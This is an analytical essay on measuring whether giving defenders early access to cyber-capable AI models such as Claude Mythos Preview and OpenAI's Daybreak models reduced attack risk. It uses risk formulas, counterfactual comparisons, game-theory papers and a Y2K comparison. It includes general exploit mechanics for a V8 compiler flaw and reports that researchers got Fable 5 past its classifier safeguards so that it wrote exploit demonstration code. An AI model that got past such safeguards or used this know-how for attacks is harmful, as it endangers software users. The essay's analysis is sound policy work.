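# Measuring whether staged defensive deployment of a dangerous AI model reduced risk

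## What is staged defensive deployment, and how is it supposed to reduce risk?

Staged defensive deployment means giving a dangerous AI model to selected defenders before the model, or anything comparable, is widely available. The defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses, so that attackers who later get the same ability have fewer left to exploit. The head start is the time between the defenders' first access to a capability and the attackers' first access to a comparable one. AI developers have tried the method mainly in computer security, where a model that can find a flaw in a program can help its user either fix it or use it to break in.

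In the best-documented case, Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic began giving software makers and other defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, while withholding it from the general public. OpenAI runs similar programs under the name Daybreak. Both companies have published a good deal about how many flaws their models find, but finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed. The difference is easiest to see by following a flaw from the programmer's error to the point where it either does damage or doesn't.

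### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker could use to cause harm. Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trace it to a networking feature that OpenBSD added in 1998. The code did not check where a certain range of data began. This was harmless by itself, but combined with a second bug and a 32-bit number that could overflow, it let a stranger crash the machine over the network.

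Finding a software flaw and using it take different skills. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is an input or piece of code that triggers the flaw in a way that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's commands. Epoch AI, a research group, stresses that this kind of cyberattack requires both a flaw and an exploit.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case that shows the steps, involving a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8's compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler could assume the position was valid and omit the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the array. To get out of V8's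 heap sandbox, a closed-off region of memory, the attacker would generally have needed a second flaw, which OpenAI's model also found. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings by hand and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw and gave it the identifier CVE-2026-15903.

That identifier marks an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the international public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Entries usually carry a severity rating, most commonly on a scale from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7 and "critical" at 9. The rating estimates how bad an attack through the flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to try one.

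Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes details only after a fix or an agreed deadline. A fix, or patch, is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives the industry's usual deadline as 90 days or, when a fix arrives sooner, about 45 days after the fix. The wait is meant to protect users, since a patch protects a machine only once somebody has installed it.

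Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can work out what it was for by reading the notice or comparing the old code with the new. Security specialists therefore distinguish zero-day exploitation, which uses a flaw before its public disclosure, from N-day exploitation, which uses it afterwards. (They also apply "zero-day" and "N-day" to the flaws themselves.) A fix that reaches users before any attacker has found the flaw prevents both. If users are slow to install it, publishing the fix may increase risk, because attackers can learn of the flaw and target machines that have not been updated. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also turn N-day flaws into working exploits.

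### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Carlini and colleagues; Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a way into a program overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits worried them more than its ability to find flaws, and was a main reason for holding it back from general release.

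The UK government's AI Security Institute ran tests in addition to the developer's own. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gives the model a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and was the first model to do so. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

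Carlini and colleagues expect such a model to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they worry that attackers might gain more during the transition, which is the reason for not releasing it to everyone at once. Their long-run expectation is based on the history of fuzzers, tools that run a program on many random inputs to find ones that crash it. When fuzzers first spread, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. This precedent is a reasonable ground for optimism about the long run, but it isn't evidence that giving defenders access a few months early makes the transition safer, and Glasswing depends on that claim.

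The project became public on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple and the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Partners could scan their own programs and open-source ones. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It also promised to report its findings publicly within 90 days. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, which matters for measurement because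 the head start began before its official date, and not on the same day for everyone.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a deliberate effort to include fields that the first group had covered thinly, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. New partners had to meet security requirements before they got access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get in.

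A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a single new model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. This was the first time Anthropic had given the public access to a model of this class, so the defenders' lead now depended partly on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

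The US government doubted that Fable 5's safeguards held well enough after Amazon researchers reported a way past them. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On Friday 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both new models. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that such a narrow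 weakness did not justify recalling a commercial product. The company later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration.

The suspension affected some defenders more than others. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco among those that kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was left without access. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the model had been withdrawn 18 days earlier. For part of June, a defender's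 access therefore depended on its location and on which version of the model it had. Any single figure for the length of the defenders' head start depends on how those weeks are counted.

Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in two ways. On 21 August it began using the model to run scans inside Claude Security, a product for business customers. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. On 6 October the company merged its access routes into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

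Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who may have what:

- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations, for work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking reported flaws. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them, with up to 75 users each.
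- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users each. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that differ by tier. In April, about 50 organisations worldwide had access to such a model. Six months later, independent researchers could apply for access if they had a passport and a phone camera.

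### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI took a slightly different approach, starting two months before Glasswing. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) opened a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the program had by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who passed an identity check got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable. Vetted users therefore got mostly permission ahead of everyone else, since the underlying ability was already on public sale behind safeguards.

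In August, OpenAI divided access to its models into two categories. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI found that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95% of an internal set of sensitive requests, while the general GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2% under Blue access.

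A closer parallel to Glasswing came in September with Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out a plan to release the model generally but reserve its advanced security work for a small group of testers at first and Daybreak Blue users later. Two days later, the company pledged $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. By then it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A program of that size spreads defence more widely than Glasswing did at its launch, but it also gives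 many more people access to permissive models. Each approved account is another possible source of leakage, meaning that outsiders obtain the model, its capability or its unpublished findings.

### The chain from finding to safety

All these programs are supposed to reduce risk through the same series of steps. A model finds a possible flaw, a person confirms it, somebody reports it to the software's maker, the maker releases a fix, and users install the fix. Risk falls only at the end, when attackers who would have come in through that flaw fail. Companies can easily count the early steps, because those happen on their own computers.

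In Anthropic's search of open-source software, a finding takes much work to confirm. The company's researchers put a program into a sealed environment and have the model rank its files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. They then start many copies of the model on the most promising files, and another copy judges whether each reported bug is real and important. The result is a candidate finding, a possible flaw that no person has confirmed. Human reviewers check the most serious candidates before anyone reports them to the software's maker. At launch, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. That sample was a poor guide to later results. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source candidates that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed a rating that serious for only 62%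 of them.

Confirmed flaws do not turn into fixes at a fixed rate either. When Glasswing launched, fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found were completely fixed, partly because the search was so new. For Patch the Planet, OpenAI's open-source effort, the company's *Daybreak* page lists 858 findings across 41 projects, 263 fixes that the team developed and tested, and 143 fixes that the projects' maintainers accepted, or one for every six findings. Some of the other findings are probably false alarms or duplicates, some are still waiting to be handled, and some may be real flaws that nobody will fix. The totals don't show how many fall into each group. Accepted fixes must also still be released and installed.

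Reporting more flaws can even mean that fewer dangerous ones get fixed. Anthropic acknowledged in May that several open-source maintainers had asked it to slow its reports down because they could not design fixes fast enough. A maintainer who spends the week on twenty moderate flaws may leave a dangerous one unfixed.

A program that finds more flaws can still give less protection, because protection also depends on how many flaws get fixed, how many machines get the fix in time, and how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have used. In an invented example, one program finds 10,000 flaws. Makers fix 10% of them, half of the affected machines get the fix in time, and attackers would otherwise have used one flaw in 1,000. The protection is equivalent to fully blocking attacks on 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5 flaws. A second program finds only 500 flaws, but in software that attackers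 care about, where they would have used one in 50. Makers fix 90%, and 90% of machines get the fix in time, so the result is 500 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 8.1 flaws, about 16 times as much protection. This calculation is much too simple to use as an estimate, because real shares would vary from flaw to flaw and attackers who are blocked may find another way in.

The chain also leaves out some benefits. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped staff at one bank in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. Stopping it didn't require a fix from any software maker. Defenders who use a model to spot intruders or tighten settings may likewise lower risk without adding entries to the CVE list.

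### Why the evidence comes from software

OpenAI says it is now applying to cybersecurity the same principle it followed in June 2025, when its models were nearing its "high" threshold for biology. The steps it lists for biology are stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. None of these produces a public record comparable to a software fix, which has a date and version number that outsiders can look up. If these steps prevented a biological attack, researchers might have nothing to count.

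Software security leaves an unusually detailed record. CVE entries, notices from software makers and the public history of open-source code show when a flaw became known and when a fix was released. Internet scans can often show which versions machines are running, and investigators publish accounts of flaws that attackers have used. Even secret findings can be dated. For flaws it could not yet describe, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document that do not reveal its contents. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the finding in April.

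The records have systematic gaps. Makers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so a count of public notices misses some successes. Coordinated disclosure keeps the newest findings unpublished for months. Victims do not always discover a break-in or learn which flaw let the attacker in, and those who do may not report it.

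## Reduced compared with what?

Even complete records of every flaw, fix and break-in during a program would not show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a stated alternative. Project Glasswing had several possible alternatives. Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on sale in April, kept it to itself, chosen other recipients, or spent the money on models that anyone could already use. The project may have reduced risk compared with one of these and increased it compared with another.

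### Defining the effect

Risk here means expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate it from how often attackers start a given type of attack, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does. They first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much AI adds.

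A program's effect is the expected harm under a named alternative minus the expected harm with the program. If attacks would cost $10 billion a year under the alternative and $9 billion with the program, the effect is $1 billion a year. A negative effect means the program increased expected harm.

The choice of period can determine whether the deployment appears to have reduced or increased risk. A fix may stop an attack two years after users install it, while the notice announcing it may provoke attacks within days. A three-month count would include most of the provoked attacks and miss most of the prevented ones.

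The baseline can be something other than the world before the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recommends also comparing a release with hypothetical alternatives, such as a more restricted release, and checking how effective the restrictions really are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the baseline is whatever other companies have released, every new model can look like a small step from the last while total risk keeps climbing. For example, ten releases that each increase risk by 7% would nearly double it.

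### Four alternatives

Anthropic's case for Glasswing compares it with immediate public release. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would soon make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. But a public release would also have given the model to the many defenders whom Glasswing left out. And an unprotected release in April may not have been the realistic alternative. If Anthropic would otherwise have waited until June and released only Fable 5, with its safeguards, then Glasswing contributed about nine weeks of early work by its partners and did not prevent an unprotected release.

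Under the second alternative, no release to anyone, Anthropic could still have used the model itself. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 6,202 candidate findings that the model rated high or critical. That work didn't require giving outsiders access, so the partners' work is a closer measure of what access added. By the same date, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The June suspension briefly resembled this alternative for the newer models, but it was too short to show up in attack figures. A longer refusal to release this model would have kept attackers from using it, but not from using the similar models that Anthropic expected other companies to build within a year.

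Anthropic could also have chosen different recipients. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie say it was sensible to start with the largest software makers, because language models work best on code similar to their training data, which is mostly popular software. They worry about everything else, such as industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software. The model is probably weakest there when used alone, but an attacker who knows the field could supply the missing expertise. Schneier and Lie want access for academic researchers and specialists in those fields. Anthropic partly addressed this concern when it added power, water and healthcare organisations in June, so the comparison is partly between giving such organisations access in April and giving it eight weeks later. Wider access would also have created more opportunities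 for leakage, which Schneier and Lie do not discuss.

The last alternative is spending the same money on models already public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives a price of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), so the $100 million in credits would buy about 4 trillion of them. The cheapest model Fort tested in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* was priced at $0.11 per million, so the same sum would buy over 200 times as many. Fort works for AISLE, a company that sells its own system for finding flaws. He gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight detected it. Only one of the eight fully recovered the subtler OpenBSD flaw. When he gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, only one identified it as safe in all three runs. Fort had also chosen the right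 function in advance, and finding it is much of the work in a program with thousands of files.

Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs internet infrastructure, tried other leading models in the same setup it used for Mythos Preview. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but failed to combine them into a working attack. That failure matters less for a defender than for an attacker, because a defender can often fix a bug without knowing how to exploit it, although an exploit helps show which bugs are urgent.

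Customers of Claude Security used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic gives no severity for the 2,100 and those customers were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Still, they suggest that whether a flaw gets patched can depend more on who receives the report than on which model found the flaw.

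Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers exploit 40 flaws in the year after a Glasswing-like program starts, and that we somehow know the number under each alternative:

| Alternative | Flaws exploited in the year | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate public release | 70 | 30 fewer |
| No release to anyone | 45 | 5 fewer |
| Same money on public models | 38 | 2 more |
| Different recipients | 34 | 6 more |

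Public release does badly in this example because attackers get the model on the first day. Scanning with public models does slightly better than the program because the scans are cheap and reach more software. Giving the model to different recipients does better still because hospitals and water utilities had few other defences. Depending on the comparison, the company could truthfully say that the program prevented 30 exploited flaws, or a critic could truthfully say that it allowed six.

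### A formula for attacks prevented

A fuller version of the earlier calculation splits the attackers' part into finding a flaw and using it, and adds one more factor at the end:

Attacks prevented = flaws found × share fixed in time × share of machines updated × chance attackers would have found the flaw × chance they would have used it × share that would not have been fixed anyway

One must subtract from this the harm from leakage and from attacks that disclosure provokes. "In time" means before attackers would have struck. The last factor excludes fixes that would have happened without the program, for example because the maker's own staff would have found the flaw.

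With invented values, a program that finds 1,000 flaws might give:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3 = 2

So finding a thousand flaws prevents two from being exploited. Estimating the harm prevented would require weighting each flaw by the damage it would have done, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company or against ten thousand.

The program can also lead to exploited flaws, which must be subtracted from the 2 it prevents. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of leaking, and a leak would lead to ten more exploited flaws. That adds an expected 0.5 exploited flaws. The program also causes about 333 fixes that would not otherwise have happened (1,000 × 0.5 × 2/3), and 40% of machines don't get them. If attackers work backwards from 0.6% of those fixes to find the flaws and attack the unpatched machines, that adds another 333 × 0.4 × 0.006 = 0.8. The net benefit is then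 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 exploited flaws prevented. If attackers do this with 1.5% of the fixes, the 0.8 rises to 2 and the program does net harm.

The values depend on the alternative. If public models given the same budget would have led to fixes for 70% of the same flaws, the last factor falls from 2/3 to 0.3 and the gross result from 2 to 0.9. If the alternative is immediate public release, the formula also needs a term for software that no partner looked at. Withholding the model protects that software because attackers don't have the model yet, but only for as long as the head start lasts.

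Changing one factor at a time shows which uncertainties matter most. These ranges are also invented:

| Factor | Starting value | Range | Attacks prevented, before subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 1,000 | 500 to 5,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Share fixed in time | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Share of machines updated | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Chance attackers would have found the flaw | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 8 |
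| Chance they would have used it | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 8 |
| Share not fixed anyway | 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

The program prevents 0.001 exploited flaws if every factor is at its low end and 648 if every factor is at its high end. The two factors that describe attackers have the widest ranges, and no company can measure them from its own data. The first depends on rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw.

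### Why the factors move together

The factors here are related, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose makers can fix only 500 flaws in time, however many they hear about. If the program finds 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000, the share fixed in time drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the program still keeps two flaws from being exploited.

Finding flaws faster could even prevent fewer attacks. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue that grows whenever usable reports arrive faster than staff can handle them. In the model, overload also makes staff worse at identifying the dangerous flaws. The quality of their sorting is 1 until the load exceeds capacity, and then falls to 1/(1 + γ × excess load), where γ measures how strongly overload affects sorting. With γ = 1 and twice the manageable load, quality drops to one half. Faghani simulated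 networks of 260 connected systems and sped up discovery by as much as ten times. Backlogs grew, and attackers compromised more of the network.

The second result follows partly from an assumption in Faghani's model that a flaw adds nothing to the chance of a break-in until it is found and joins the backlog. In practice, a flaw that a defender finds and keeps private doesn't become more dangerous by being found, and an attacker may already know about a flaw that nobody has reported. The limit on repair capacity doesn't depend on this assumption. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models attackers gathering around each unpatched flaw, also treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In its main result, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so faster discovery can't make up for slow patching.

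Which flaws get fixed matters as much as how many. If 100 of the same 1,000 flaws are severe, and attackers use 41% of the severe flaws they find and 1% of the others, the average is still 5%. If makers fix 95% of the severe flaws and 45% of the others, they fix half overall, and the program prevents 3.4 exploited flaws. If they start with the easiest fixes instead, and fix 5% of the severe flaws and 55% of the others, they still fix half and every average in the formula stays the same, but the program prevents only 0.6 exploited flaws.

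A flaw that is easy for Mythos Preview to find is probably easier for attackers to find too, so fixing it is more valuable, but another defender is also more likely to have fixed it without the model. Attackers look for unpatched machines, so when 60% of machines are patched, successful attacks may fall by much less than 60%.

### When a defenders-first release wins

Two theoretical models from 2026 directly compare ways of releasing an AI model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an AI company, one defender and one attacker. The company decides how many weeks the defender has the new model before the attacker gets it. Zero weeks is a public release. Under an embargo, the defender and the attacker both keep the previous model.

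Each side can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Another 11% of machines then install the patch each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it. A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds.

Nobody has measured those weekly chances. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security specialist and estimate them from test results. With Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it successfully. With Opus 4.6, an attacker's chances were 22% for finding the flaw and 14% for writing the exploit. A step with a 26% weekly chance takes 1/0.26, or about 3.8 weeks, on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after about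 7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so early access puts the defender slightly ahead instead of three weeks behind.

When both sides always had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 on the study's scale and left the defender hardly better off. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker returned the frequency to 0.27, and this head start was the company's best choice. When the researchers varied the estimated probabilities at random, giving defenders some head start was the best choice in 95% of runs for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier model.

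The 24-week figure is much less certain than the direction of the result. The best period is 12 weeks when the game includes one flaw and 24 when it includes two. The computation becomes too demanding beyond three flaws, whereas Glasswing deals with thousands. The answer also depends on how much delay costs the company. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that, so they chose a value from the range in which an intermediate period is best. They present the result as support for a strategy, not as a precise duration.

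Other assumptions affect the ranking itself. The game assumes that the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the company releases the model, which rules out theft and competitors, and that a single defender stands for everyone. If the selected defenders are responsible for only 40% of the exposed software, the other 60% is roughly where it would be under an embargo, with old models on both sides, and the benefit shrinks to about 40% of its former size. Leakage is more serious. Attackers could have the model while most defenders were still waiting for access, which would be worse than a public release. A game with one defender can't represent that situation, and a leak in it could at worst put both sides level again.

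### Who loses while others catch up

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers stay behind. Sophisticated attackers can steal the model, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable model from elsewhere. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something easy and public. Defenders outside the program also look for substitutes. If sophisticated attackers find one faster than those defenders do, restriction gives the attackers an advantage they would not have had under an open release. In the paper's illustrative baseline, attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43.

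Immediate release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers need five years on average to catch up without the model and defenders need eight months, immediate release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to both. The speed of catching up therefore supports release only when attackers catch up faster than defenders.

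For a defenders-first period, Commey calculates the probability that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the period in years. Commey's baseline is μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, which means a defender takes about 146 days on average. With these rates, the 168 days from *The Oracle's Gambit* give a 58% chance of success. The 63 days between Glasswing's announcement and Fable 5 give 33%, although Fable 5's safeguards may have kept much of the capability from attackers for longer. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), a full year gives 11%, which is already close to the limit of one in nine for an unlimited period.

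The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to catch up in the first month as in any later one, which seems too pessimistic for a model well ahead of its rivals. If nobody can catch up during the first six months, the 168-day figure rises from 58% to 68%, but the 63-day figure rises only from 33% to 35%, because the main limit over a short period is the defenders' speed. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, shipping a patch and getting it onto every machine takes about 134 days. The two models use roughly the same speed, but neither model's speed comes from observing a real program.

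Commey's overall ranking of policies is fragile. In the baseline, a defenders-first period of 1.72 years narrowly beats publishing the safeguarded model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which anyone could then download and run. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights win 43.6% of the time, a defenders-first period 31.3%, lasting controlled access 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights 6.8%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Wider ranges for the assumptions raise the share for lasting controlled access to 32.3%, and narrower ranges cut it to 7.7%. Of the 642 wins for a defenders-first period, 118 are nearly ties.

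The case for giving defenders access first therefore holds under somewhat weaker assumptions, but only if the selected defenders cover much of the exposed software and finish their repairs before attackers catch up. The case for it over public release also depends on misuse by opportunistic attackers being a serious problem, because a delay holds them back most. Neither model covers the simplest alternative to Glasswing, which is to give the same defenders the same budget for AI models they can already buy.

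## What does Y2K show about judging a disaster that did not happen?

If attacks do not surge once a dangerous model becomes widely available, its developer can credit the defenders' head start, and sceptics can reply that the danger was never great. People have had the same argument about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, for over 25 years. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing their computers for 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong that day.

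### The fault and the repairs

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1999 was 99 and 2000 was 00. Programmers adopted the habit in the 1960s, when storage was expensive, and few expected their programs to last until the end of the century. These programs went wrong when they compared a date before January 1, 2000 with one on or after it. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes payroll software at Berlin's German Opera that treated 2000 as 1900. It calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95, and the parents lost a family subsidy.

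Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which was a lasting repair but expensive. They could also keep two digits and have the program work out the century, for example by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but the program in this example would fail again in 2020. Many organisations replaced their old systems instead. Organisations also had to check embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, factory machinery and power stations, which often had their own clocks.

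GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) that 21% of the federal government's most important systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% were ready by December 1999.

The cost is much less certain. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collected these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
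|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a technology research firm | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

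These figures followed no agreed method, and many organisations just multiplied their lines of code by a dollar. Some of the money paid for new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) put Britain's national spending at £20 billion. The government put its own central cost at £380 million in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament.

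### What went wrong

The Senate Special Committee counted hundreds of failures, most of them small and soon repaired. Slot machines stopped in Delaware, taxi meters failed in China, and $50 million in payments to American hospitals and nursing homes was delayed by a day. The Pentagon temporarily could not process data from a satellite intelligence system, which Thomas blames on a botched Y2K repair. The worst harm he describes was in England, where a laboratory computer used by nine hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

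Nobody has a reliable count of the failures. Thirty-two countries told the official international centre that they had no incidents, although news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Accounts differ even for nuclear power stations. The committee listed minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants, Goodwin wrote that safety systems had failed at ten, and Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns.

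### The argument that most of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that little would happen. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, gives the fullest version of the sceptical case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some countries, and many small firms everywhere, did little to prepare.
2. They had few serious failures.
3. Their computers were about as vulnerable as those of organisations that prepared thoroughly.
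4. Organisations that prepared thoroughly would therefore also have had few serious failures without most of the work.

Quiggin would have fixed the few systems that had to run without interruption and repaired the rest only if they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before the date. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs were already handling the new dates. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if all further repairs stopped. This was a real prediction, and it turned out well. But the lack of critical failures in 1999 was partly the result of repairs already made, so it is better evidence against the last few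 months of spending than against the whole program.

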